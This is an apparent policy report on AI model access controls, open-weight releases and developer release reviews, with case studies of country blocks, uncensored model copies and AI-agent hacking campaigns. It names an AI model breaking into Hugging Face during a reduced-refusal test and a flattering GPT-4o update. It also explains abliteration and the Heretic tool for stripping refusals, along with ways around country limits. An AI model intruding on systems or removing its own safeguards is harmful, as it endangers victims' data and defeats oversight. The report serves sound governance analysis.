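In the first days of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. The Philippines also blocked it for a few days.

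Malaysia's regulator had already sent formal notices to X and to xAI, Grok's developer. It found from their replies that the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse, which does not stop the model from making an image. X restricted image generation to paying customers and then, in mid-January, said Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. It also said it would block users from generating such images in countries where they were illegal.

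The authorities that blocked Grok were responding to harm that had already happened, whereas the US government was trying to prevent a harm that nobody had reported. The evidence for acting was much stronger in Grok's case, but the victims' pictures were already circulating by the time the blocks began.

### Features held back from the European Union

Developers sometimes stay out of a market before any authority orders them to. Google postponed the EU launch of Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not received enough information about the product. Bard launched in the EU in July 2023, nearly four months after it launched in the United States and Britain.

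Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the EU because of a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products. The company said that complying could weaken users' privacy and security. Mac owners in Europe could use the features in English from October 2024, because the law did not cover the Mac's operating system, but iPhones in the EU did not get them until spring 2025. The iPhone delay is therefore not evidence that the features were more dangerous in Europe.

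In 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe because regulations there were too unpredictable. When it published the Llama 3.2 weights that September, the licence did not allow people living in the EU or companies based there to use the multimodal models. Legally cautious companies, such as banks, would comply, but the restriction could not stop someone willing to break the licence from using a copy obtained elsewhere.

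Companies also have an interest in blaming regulation for a delay, since doing so puts pressure on lawmakers and may hide that a product wasn't ready. A late launch is better evidence of a law's influence if a regulator confirms having raised questions about the product, as Ireland's did with Bard.

### Anthropic's limits on regions and ownership

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended the restriction to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by owners in China or other unsupported regions. A firm in Singapore with a 60% owner based in Shanghai would therefore lose access even if all its staff and servers were in Singapore.

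Anthropic reviewed the matter itself and defended the rule on security grounds. It argued that authorities could compel the companies it excludes to hand over data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that those companies could use Claude's answers to train rival models. The rule changes who may be a customer but not the model or its safeguards. It also protects Anthropic from competitors, so the company's commercial interest and its stated security concern both favor the rule. The rule is a crude measure of intent, since many of the excluded businesses presumably want the model for ordinary work.

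### How country limits work and where they leak

Developers and governments usually combine several controls, because each one checks something different.

| Control | What it checks | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Where the connection appears to come from | A virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country |
| Phone number or payment card | Where the user has an account | A rented number, a foreign card or a friend |
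| App store region | Which country the store account belongs to | A second account, or a copy installed earlier |
| Company checks | Where a business is registered and who owns it | A reseller or a company with hidden owners |
| Block by internet providers | Which site or service the user is trying to reach | A VPN, or another service that includes the same model |

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied Italy's ChatGPT ban using the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools for evading blocks, so many of them apparently found a way around the ban within days.

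Organised users can evade limits on a much larger scale. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer. Staff had to find patterns across many accounts to detect the operation.

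A country limit can be worthwhile even if some people get around it. Most people who would make an abusive image on impulse will not set up a foreign account to do it, so a limit may prevent much casual harm. It does much less against a state-backed group, the kind of user the US order cited. The order also put the burden of enforcement on everyone else, because a professional hacker can present false papers more easily than an honest foreign student can get a licence.

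### Hosted models and apps with public weights

Anthropic and its cloud partners hosted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the company could switch them off worldwide in less than five hours. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before Italy's order, and Microsoft was already offering the model on its own servers. The order applied to how DeepSeek handled data, and people in Italy could still download R1 or use another company's copy.

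Blocking DeepSeek's app doesn't stop people from running R1 on their own computers, because its weights are public. That may not matter if the concern is privacy, since someone who runs the model locally sends nothing to DeepSeek. But if the danger is what the model can do, such as writing working exploits, the block leaves that ability in the country. Before ordering a block, an authority should therefore ask whether the harm comes from the company's service or from the model.

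*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) observes that export controls face the same limit. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 less than a month after the United States lifted its order on Fable 5. The US government could have barred American companies from using Kimi K3, but it could not have shut the model down in other countries, or even on every private computer in the United States.

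### Whether a block shows that a model was dangerous

These cases show that an authority can remove a hosted model from a country within hours or days, and that developers will often change a product to restore access. They are much weaker evidence of how dangerous the models were, because a block also depends on the law, the people in office and how the company responds. For example, Italy took ChatGPT offline while other EU countries with the same privacy law left it running, but the chatbot was probably not dangerous only in Italy.

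Well-known cases also mislead readers about how often launches go wrong. Suppose developers open 500 services in new countries and authorities block ten of them. Someone who reads only about those ten will think launches usually go wrong, although 98% went ahead. But some of the other 490 may have done harm that nobody noticed, or taken place where no regulator had the power to act. A developer therefore can't use a list of blocks to estimate how likely its next launch is to cause harm.

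The return of a service is equally hard to interpret. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier as a safeguard, but the negotiations also produced promises about future models, and outsiders cannot tell which of these persuaded the government. The lack of a known attack between 9 and 12 June also does not show that the original safeguards were adequate, because three days is a short time for an attack to happen and be discovered.

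Researchers would need to compare countries to estimate what a block achieved. Suppose complaints about abusive images fall from 100 a week to 40 in a country that blocks a service, and from 100 to 70 in a similar country that does not. If complaints would have fallen equally in both countries without the block, it prevented about 30 complaints a week, not 60. This comparison would be difficult for Grok because X tightened the safeguards for users everywhere within days of the first blocks.

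## What has been observed after weights were published

Malaysia's regulator could ask X and xAI how they dealt with abuse of Grok, because the companies ran the chatbot. No company has comparable records of abuse for a model that people download and run themselves. Researchers have to rely on what users leave in public and the occasional file that somebody exposes or hands over.

| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
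|---|---|---|
| Download counts | How often people or programs fetched a file | How often anyone used it, and copies passed on elsewhere |
| Pages on model-sharing sites | Who posted a model and what they say it came from | Models with false or missing descriptions |
| Public program code | Which models programmers build on | Private code, and whether anyone uses the program |
| Files an attacker left exposed | The models, commands and targets in an attack | Attackers who were more careful |
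| Company answers to investigators | Business use that involved no purchase | Companies that nobody asked |

### Copies without safeguards

People who remove an open-weight model's safeguards often post the result on Hugging Face, with a word such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" in its name. Abliteration removes refusals without further training, by comparing the model's internal activity on requests it refuses and requests it answers, then suppressing the pattern that goes with refusing.

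*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), from the AI security company 10a Labs, gives the most detailed count of uncensored models and related files on Hugging Face. The team searched the site for 55 telltale terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 known producers had posted. GPT-5 classified 12,360 of the 17,727 results, which dated from January 2024 to early March 2026, as connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 were original uncensored models and 8,164 were compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a home computer. The rest were harmful training data or blends of several models.

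No person checked GPT-5's sorting, so its error rate is unknown. The search also missed models with innocent-sounding names and those on other sites, such as China's ModelScope. Earlier researchers used different methods and got different totals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. Garcia and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Sokhansanj, who counted 8,608 and found that such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so a model labeled "uncensored" may still refuse some.

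Removing a model's safeguards used to require some knowledge of its internal workings, but in late 2025 a free tool called Heretic reduced the job to a single command. People posted about 89 new uncensored models a month over the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month over the four and a half months after it. Heretic accounted for a little over half of the later models, but the rest still came to about 155 a month, so the tool explains only part of the increase.

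Most of the copies come from a few base models. According to Garcia and colleagues, 57% derive from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones. Meta's Llama makes up about half of the Western group and Alibaba's Qwen 80% of the Chinese group, or roughly 30% of the total each. Together with Google's Gemma and the French company Mistral's models, they account for nearly four-fifths of the copies. About 41% of the copies have between 3 and 8 billion weights, far fewer than the models that came close to the leaders in hacking tests. Larger models are modified too. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release.

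### What download counts mean

Lin and colleagues found an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model, or about 179 million in all. The tenth most popular model had about 2.6 million, so the top ten accounted for at least 14% of the total. A typical model probably had far fewer than the average.

Download counts are also a poor measure of use. A program that fetches the same file every time it restarts can add thousands of downloads, while a company can download a model once and use it millions of times. A developer that looks only at its own page will also miss downloads of versions other people have made. *Economies of Open Intelligence* examined downloads across Hugging Face. In its 2025 figures, models that someone had trained further or compressed accounted for at least 41% of downloads.

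Code on GitHub gives a somewhat better idea of what people want the copies for. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications there that used or recommended an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document processing tools made up 16% each. The researchers classed 411 applications as explicitly malicious, including nine built to generate malware. The other three-quarters could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. A malware generator on GitHub shows what its developer intended, but not whether anyone has used it in an attack.

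### Sexual images

Image generators provide some of the clearest evidence of harm from open weights. Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. Their sources include the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet. Kapoor and colleagues had described adult victims by early 2024.

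The evidence linking this kind of abuse to open models is fairly strong overall, but much weaker for a single picture, which may contain no sign of the model that made it. "Most common" is only a ranking, so it doesn't show how many images or victims there are.

People have also used closed models for the same purpose, such as Grok in January 2026. Campaigners could estimate the number of Grok's images because it posted them on a public social network. Nobody can take a similar sample of images made on private computers, so the totals can't be compared.

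### Break-ins in South Korea and elsewhere

In autumn 2026, an attacker broke into at least seven South Korean banks and other financial firms, exposing the personal data of at least 68,000 people (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). The security company CrowdStrike found the attacker's server. Some of its folders were open to anyone and contained records of the attacker's sessions and settings for ARTEX, a Chinese tool that uses AI agents to probe networks for weaknesses.

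According to CrowdStrike findings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), the attacker's main model was DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 have public weights, while Grok 4.6 is closed. Claude Code can run on other companies' models, so its use doesn't prove that a Claude model was involved, although some headlines said the attacker used Claude.

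The files are good evidence of which models the attacker used, but weaker evidence that publishing the weights made the attack possible. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a company that resells API access. If that company passed the requests on to DeepSeek's own servers, the attack could have happened even if DeepSeek had kept the weights private. If the company ran its own copy of the model, the attack depended on the published weights. Either way, the attacker could also have used Grok for some of the work.

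Later in October, CrowdStrike found a similar campaign by a group it calls Vapor Panda and links to China. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) says the group used DeepSeek and another commercial model. The group targeted more than 200 organisations and broke into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026). CrowdStrike recovered the agents' own records from a server the group had left exposed at times. These records are strong evidence about the tools, but neither CrowdStrike's account nor the press coverage cites confirmation from a government or victim.

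Fraud is harder to attribute to a particular model, because a victim sees only the message, and fluent text from open and closed models looks much the same. Bengio and colleagues write that criminals' use of AI for scams is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

### Defence, research and languages

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its July break-in after commercial models refused. This is the best-documented case of published weights helping in an emergency. The model helped staff do in hours what would normally take days, and the stolen passwords and other sensitive data in the records did not have to leave the company's systems. Hugging Face afterwards advised other defenders to have a vetted model ready on their own machines. The company has an interest in promoting open models, but it published a detailed technical account, *Anatomy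 of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

People disagree about how far the case generalises. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI considers this overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that the testers couldn't finish. An attacker can use the same willingness that helped Hugging Face's staff.

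The benefit to safety research is easier to document because researchers publish their results. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the most capable ones. Some research that needed weights has also helped people remove safeguards. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusals depend largely on a single pattern in a model's internal activity, which helped explain why safety training is fragile. Abliteration removes safeguards by suppressing that pattern.

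There is less evidence about versions for local languages. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that over 75% of those with any language label were labeled as supporting English. A model can have several language labels, so the figure does not show how many people have adapted models for Swahili or Thai. Whoever posts a model adds the labels, and nobody has to test the model first.

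### American companies and Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House of Representatives' Homeland Security Committee (2026) and Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had spent seven months on it and used as case studies Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor.

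Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on computing and operation for each of 25 Chinese model families it had deployed. It estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that both companies said they had paid no Chinese developer. Sales figures would therefore have missed all of this use.

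Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor chose Chinese models mostly because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough. These three cases don't show what share of American firms have made the same choice, and the House committees call their examples "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

The chairs compare the trend with the spread of telecoms equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. The United States later set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairs accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Their remaining worries include dependence on Chinese suppliers and hidden differences in behaviour that ordinary tests may not detect. The Airbnb and DoorDash figures are evidence of dependence, but not of hidden differences in behaviour.

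*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 recommendations. They include building American open-weight models, testing Chinese ones systematically, and keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also include a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models in a product.

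### Why few recorded cases prove little

Misuse of a hosted model leaves a record with the host. An attack with a private copy of an open model becomes a recorded case only if the victim notices it, investigators find the attacker's files and the files identify the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals carry out 1,000 attacks with hosted models and 1,000 with private copies. If hosts detect 30% of the first kind and investigators trace 1% of the second, the public record will contain 300 cases involving hosted models and 10 involving private copies.

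A version of the 3/*n* rule for pilots applies here. If *q* is the chance that an attack is discovered and traced to a private copy, a year without a recorded case is still compatible with up to about 3/*q* attacks, or 300 if *q* is 1%. This limit assumes that each attack has the same independent chance of discovery. Careful attackers are less likely to get caught, so the true number could be higher.

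The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it can be to identify the model behind an attack. According to *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (华, 2026), the company had detailed records of the intruder's actions but didn't know whether the model was hosted or open. *GPT内测失控，入侵Hugging Face！GLM-5.2追查万条记录救场* (杨, 2026) reports that within a week OpenAI confirmed its own closed models had carried out the break-in during a test with reduced refusals. If the intruder had used a private copy of an open model, no developer could have identified it in the same way.

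The lack of a recorded catastrophe is better evidence than the lack of recorded small crimes, because a disaster is hard to miss. But this evidence applies only to the models people have had so far, not to more capable ones. Many benefits also go unrecorded. The details of Airbnb's daily use of Qwen became public because two committees asked for them, but a small clinic that runs a model privately may never tell anyone.

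### Tracing copies and monitoring sharing sites

Tracing a modified copy to its source would show which releases people alter most and which products contain a model with a known fault. The page for a copy often names its parent, and Garcia and colleagues determined the origin of all but 6.3% of the entries they collected. If someone hides the origin by leaving it out, researchers who have the file can compare the weights, since light fine-tuning leaves most of them close to their original values. A bill of materials would help an honest company find out what its suppliers use, but it wouldn't help trace copies used by criminals, who wouldn't fill one in.

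Sharing sites can do more than developers because they control the download pages, but they have used that power sparingly. Of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found, Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% as unsuitable for some audiences, and a mark doesn't stop anyone from downloading the file.

Compressed copies may be a better target than original models because three accounts had made 52% of the copies, whereas at least 1,055 accounts had posted originals, most of them only one each. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Garcia and colleagues say its models persist elsewhere, though they don't say how many. Someone else can compress the same original again, or run Heretic on the developer's official release.

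Removal would therefore hinder casual users more than determined ones. It could still have a noticeable effect, because many people install whatever is easiest. About 43% of the applications on GitHub mention Ollama, a program that installs a model with one command, compared with 14% that mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Removal would also hinder some legitimate users, including security teams that need a model that will examine an attack.

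Companies that rent out access to open models can log requests and ban customers, as developers can with their own APIs. Large models need expensive hardware, so many attackers may prefer to rent, as the attacker in South Korea apparently did. But some hosts advertise their lack of restrictions. Venice.ai offers several uncensored models and paid the creator of a popular uncensored family to make one for it. Other people then posted 73 repackaged copies of that model on Hugging Face, where people who had never been Venice customers could get them.

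## How developers review a decision to publish weights

A developer has to finish its review before it publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies that other people have repackaged and passed on. Many developers now have written rules for this review. Zhang describes them as if-then commitments, which became common after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. If a model's dangerous ability passes a stated threshold, the company has to take measures that it chose in advance. It might limit the model to verified users or, at a higher threshold, keep it from the public altogether.

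Such a rule works only if the company can tell whether a model has passed the threshold. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out, even after extensive tests, that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still add safeguards later because it hosted the model, but a developer that published weights despite the same doubt would not have that option.

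### Green, yellow and red zones

The guide by Concordia AI and Z.ai sorts models into three zones. Tse and colleagues attach a different decision to each.

| Zone | When a model belongs there | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies that others have stripped of safeguards or retrained for harm | Publishes the weights with documentation, then watches for reports of problems |
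| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting sites | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted or approved users, or offers an API while it reviews the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line", an outcome defined in advance as unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release |

The condition for the green zone is demanding because it also covers altered copies of the model. Open and hosted models differ most in the yellow zone. A host can sell a yellow-zone model indefinitely if it checks customers' identities and filters their requests, but those measures end when the weights become public. A yellow-zone model should therefore stay unpublished until the risk changes, which might happen, for example, if the developer removes the dangerous ability or defenders repair the systems it threatens. Tse and colleagues don't specify how much evidence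 should move a model from yellow to green, though they want developers to report how uncertain their risk estimates are.

Developers also decide how much testing a model needs by comparing it with the best closed models. An open model that exceeds them needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit. One that equals them needs standardised tests, and one well below them needs only lighter checks. This saves effort, but the bar rises as closed models improve. A model well below the leaders in December 2026 may be much more capable than one that matched them in 2025, but it would get a lighter review. The red lines stay fixed, but a lighter review is more likely to miss a model that has crossed one.

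Z.ai helped write a guide that others may use to judge the company, and the guide uses Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as an example. But the guide is stricter than a purely self-serving document would be, because few strong models could easily meet its condition for the green zone.

### Meta's thresholds

The April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains that the same standards apply to open, API and closed releases.

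Meta rates each model before it adds safeguards. The rating is "high" if releasing the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack with large-scale casualties. Meta can still release such a model if it shows that safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta rates a model "critical" if even continuing to develop it would be dangerous, or if it would uniquely enable an attack in a way that safeguards can't prevent.

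For hacking, Meta starts with simple capture-the-flag challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves less than 75% of every category, the rating is moderate or lower. The bar is lower than it sounds. A model that solves a challenge with probability *p* on each independent attempt has a chance of solving it at least once in ten of

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

This reaches 75% when *p* is only about 13%. A model that passes the bar is rated high until it has taken harder tests. Completing at least one attack in ten attempts on a realistic company network, without setting off an alarm, would be one way to confirm the rating. Kimi K3's one success in ten on the British institute's simulated network would not have counted, because that network had no alarms.

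Meta gives an example of what it would accept in biology from a model rated above moderate. The model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of dangerous requests in a standard test, and at least 40% when testers try to bypass its safeguards. If bypass attempts succeed 60% of the time and are independent, someone who makes three has a 94% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.4³). A host may notice the attempts and close the account, but nobody monitors attempts on a private copy.

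When Meta considers publishing weights, it assumes a stronger attacker, one who can train the model further. To estimate the worst case, it also trains the model on dangerous subjects itself, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Researchers have easily removed trained-in refusals, so refusals alone could hardly qualify a model with a high biological risk rating for open release.

Meta compares a model's risk with what attackers could do without any general-purpose AI, which is a stricter baseline than the usual marginal-risk comparison. In principle, this means Meta can't justify releasing a dangerous model on the grounds that a rival has already published a similar one. OpenAI, by contrast, used existing open models as part of its case for releasing gpt-oss.

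The April version made it easier for a model to be rated high. Under the 2025 version, a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, but now a substantial contribution is enough, so more models should qualify. The April version also loosened the instruction for high-rated models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so the protection now depends much more on how Meta judges its own safeguards.

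### OpenAI's stages and safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, it trains models without an internet connection and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

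The company also wants its reviews to work towards safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability makes AI models harder to predict.

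That guidance is about training. A safety case for publishing weights would have to cover altered copies too, and might rest on four claims:

- The developer's harmful training came close to the worst that a specified attacker could achieve.
- The altered model stayed below the danger threshold.
- The tests measure abilities that matter in a real attack.
- Foreseeable tools will not make the published model much more dangerous later.

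If the four claims are independent and reviewers are 90% confident in each, they should be only about 66% confident that all four are true (0.9⁴). Setting out the argument this way also shows which claim most needs further evidence. For gpt-oss, the fourth claim was especially weak because newer closed models can help attackers improve an older open one.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) offers voluntary guidance for any large developer. It recommends that companies set limits on tolerable risk and check them whenever they decide whether to proceed with a major stage of development or deployment. It also recommends structured access or staged release, which for a developer that intends to publish weights means offering the model through an API first. The company should record which options it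 considered and why it chose one, so that a later reviewer can see whether it seriously considered keeping the weights private.

### Who decides and who can object

Under Meta's framework, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a model, demand more tests or require stronger safeguards. Another part of the framework requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment, so it is unclear whether the director can approve a model alone. The board of directors oversees the company's compliance with its product rules and the law, but the framework does not give it a vote on each model.

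Meta's employees can report a breach of the framework anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. But the reports go to the Chief AI Officer, the director and an internal governance team. If an employee reported one of those two executives for approving a dangerous release, that executive would receive the report.

OpenAI has a more independent body, the Safety and Security Committee of its nonprofit parent. The committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that it had twice formally requested a delay and had often asked for more information. This is good evidence that the committee uses its power, especially because a critic of the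 company reports it. The testimony does not establish whether gpt-oss was one of the two cases.

Outsiders can also influence a decision without having a vote on it. For example, OpenAI adopted about half of METR's recommendations on the gpt-oss study. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The pilot includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These assessors can see more than an outside tester with an API account, but they depend on the company for access.

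Tse and colleagues recommend risk committees and review boards, and cite proposals for special committees on open-weight releases with emergency plans. They let each company choose who makes the final decision.

### Whether pilots and new countries trigger a review

The written rules deal much more directly with publishing weights than with entering a new country.

| Rules | Publishing weights | Ending a pilot | Entering a new country |
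|---|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | Test again | Test again, because the release mode changes | Not on the list of triggers |
| Meta | Update the safety report | Include the pilot's findings in the report on the wider release | No specific trigger |
| OpenAI | Review before outside release | Not a separate stage | Not a separate stage |
| Barrett and colleagues | Decide whether to proceed | Decide again if it is a major stage | Document the setting, laws and norms |

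Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after a material change in the training data, later training, design, tools or release mode. Their list does not include launching an unchanged model in a new country, such as Kenya. But they also say that risk depends on the deployment environment and on how well a society can withstand harm, both of which differ between countries. The omission makes more sense in a guide to open weights, which reach every country at once. A company using the list for a hosted model would need to add new countries and languages.

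If a model is likely to be more capable than earlier ones in an area of catastrophic risk, Meta requires a preliminary assessment before trying it on a small share of users. An update like the flattering version of GPT-4o would not need this assessment, because flattery is not one of those areas. Meta would also have to revise its safety report if any change in circumstances materially altered the risk. Entering a new country could be such a change, but someone at Meta would first have to notice that the risk was different there.

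### Six releases compared

| Model | Ability found | Tests | Delay | Outside review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Below OpenAI's "High" level, even after harmful training | Malicious fine-tuning | About three weeks beyond the planned date | METR reviewed the methods | Weights published in August 2025 |
| Kimi K3 | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, well behind US leaders | British and US hacking tests | 11 days after hosted launch | Preliminary government study four days before the weights | Weights published in July 2026 |
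| GLM-5.3 | Close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits | Z.ai's tests and partners' evaluations | Two weeks | Security partners before, governments after | Weights published in August 2026 |
| Muse Spark | High chemical and biological risk before safeguards | Meta's tests with and without safeguards | No date set | – | Hosted only |
| Muse Glimmer | Small model with 30 billion weights | – | None | – | Weights published in August 2026 |
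| Muse Spark 1.2 | Within Meta's limits for release, according to Meta | Meta's tests after extra safety training | 66 days after Meta promised the weights | – | Weights published in October 2026 |

OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss twice. In June 2025, Altman said that the researchers had achieved something unexpected and needed more time. In July, days before the new release date, he announced a further delay for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, saying that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August. Of the six cases, this one has the most detailed public account of what an attacker could do by changing the model.

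Moonshot left little time for outside evidence to affect its decision to release Kimi K3's weights. The British and American institutes published their preliminary study on a Thursday, and the weights came out the following Monday. Unless the institutes had shared their results earlier, Moonshot had one full working day to consider them. The findings did not clearly justify halting the release, but four days was too short to find out how much the model's results would improve with further training.

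Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then opened API access on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later, only after it had finished its safety evaluations and other preparations. The US government's assessment came out in September, too late to affect the release. The guide does not place GLM-5.3 in a zone. If Z.ai applied its own scheme, it must have concluded that even a copy retrained for harm posed a broadly acceptable risk, which is hard to claim about a model that can build working exploits without human help.

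### The Muse models

In its preparedness report for Muse Spark, Meta rated the model's chemical and biological risk before safeguards as high. Meta offered the model in its own products from April 2026 but did not publish the weights. This fits the company's rules, because Meta could run filters around a hosted model and watch for abuse.

Meta published Muse Glimmer on 10 August and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, as Ars Technica's *Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy* (2026) reports. Meta released those weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, confirms that this is version 1.2 with further safety training, intended to help it resist misuse when run without external filters.

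The April framework may not have covered Muse Glimmer at all, because of the model's size. The framework applies to a model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, or that is likely to be unusually capable in a dangerous area. Training takes roughly six calculations per active weight for each token of text. A model with 30 billion weights would therefore reach the limit only after about 560 trillion tokens, around a thousand times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their filtering experiments. Even Muse Spark Open, which uses 42 billion of its 816 billion weights for each token, would need about 400 trillion. Whether the framework covers such models therefore depends mostly on whether they are likely to be unusually capable in a dangerous area, which Meta's staff judge.

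Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model met the thresholds for release under a newer set of rules, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta put detailed results in a model card and promised to publish a full evaluation report soon, so people could download the model before they could read the full report.

Several things could explain why Meta withheld the weights of the first Muse Spark but published those of a later version. The later version might know less about dangerous biology, the new rules might set a different limit, or Meta might have decided that the extra safety training was enough protection. The last would be the weakest reason, because attackers can usually undo such training. The most useful figure would be the model's score after Meta had trained it to be harmful.

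Meta also made the model easier to adapt and run. On the day of release, it supported a free tool for fine-tuning the model. Meta says the model can run on two Mac Studio desktop computers. Retraining such a large model takes much more computing power than running it, but one well-equipped group could post an altered copy for others to run on two suitable desktops. Meta's review therefore had to consider those users too.

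### What a two-week delay can achieve

A developer that hosts a model for a period before publishing its weights can correct faults before anyone else has a copy. It can also give security teams time to repair software that the model might help people attack. These benefits can last after the weights are published, even though the developer no longer controls the model.

Two weeks is short for either purpose. Commey's formula for a head start gives defenders about a 9% chance of finishing first with a two-week delay, if they need about five months on average and attackers need just over a year to find another suitable model. The chance rises to about 85% for a company that can fix its own servers in a week on average. A short delay can therefore help a cloud company that controls its machines, but it does almost nothing for a hospital that must wait for a supplier's patch and then test it.

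The choice of partners matters for the same reason. A security firm that finds a flaw but does not tell the software's maker may protect its own customers but leave others exposed when the developer publishes the weights.

Selling API access during the delay also reduces the defenders' advantage, because attackers can sign up too, and Anthropic's researchers later found simple ways past GLM-5.3's safeguards. The host could still log attackers' requests and close their accounts, so the two-week delay was not the same as publishing immediately. But defenders' head start over API users was only as long as the time they had the model before the API opened.

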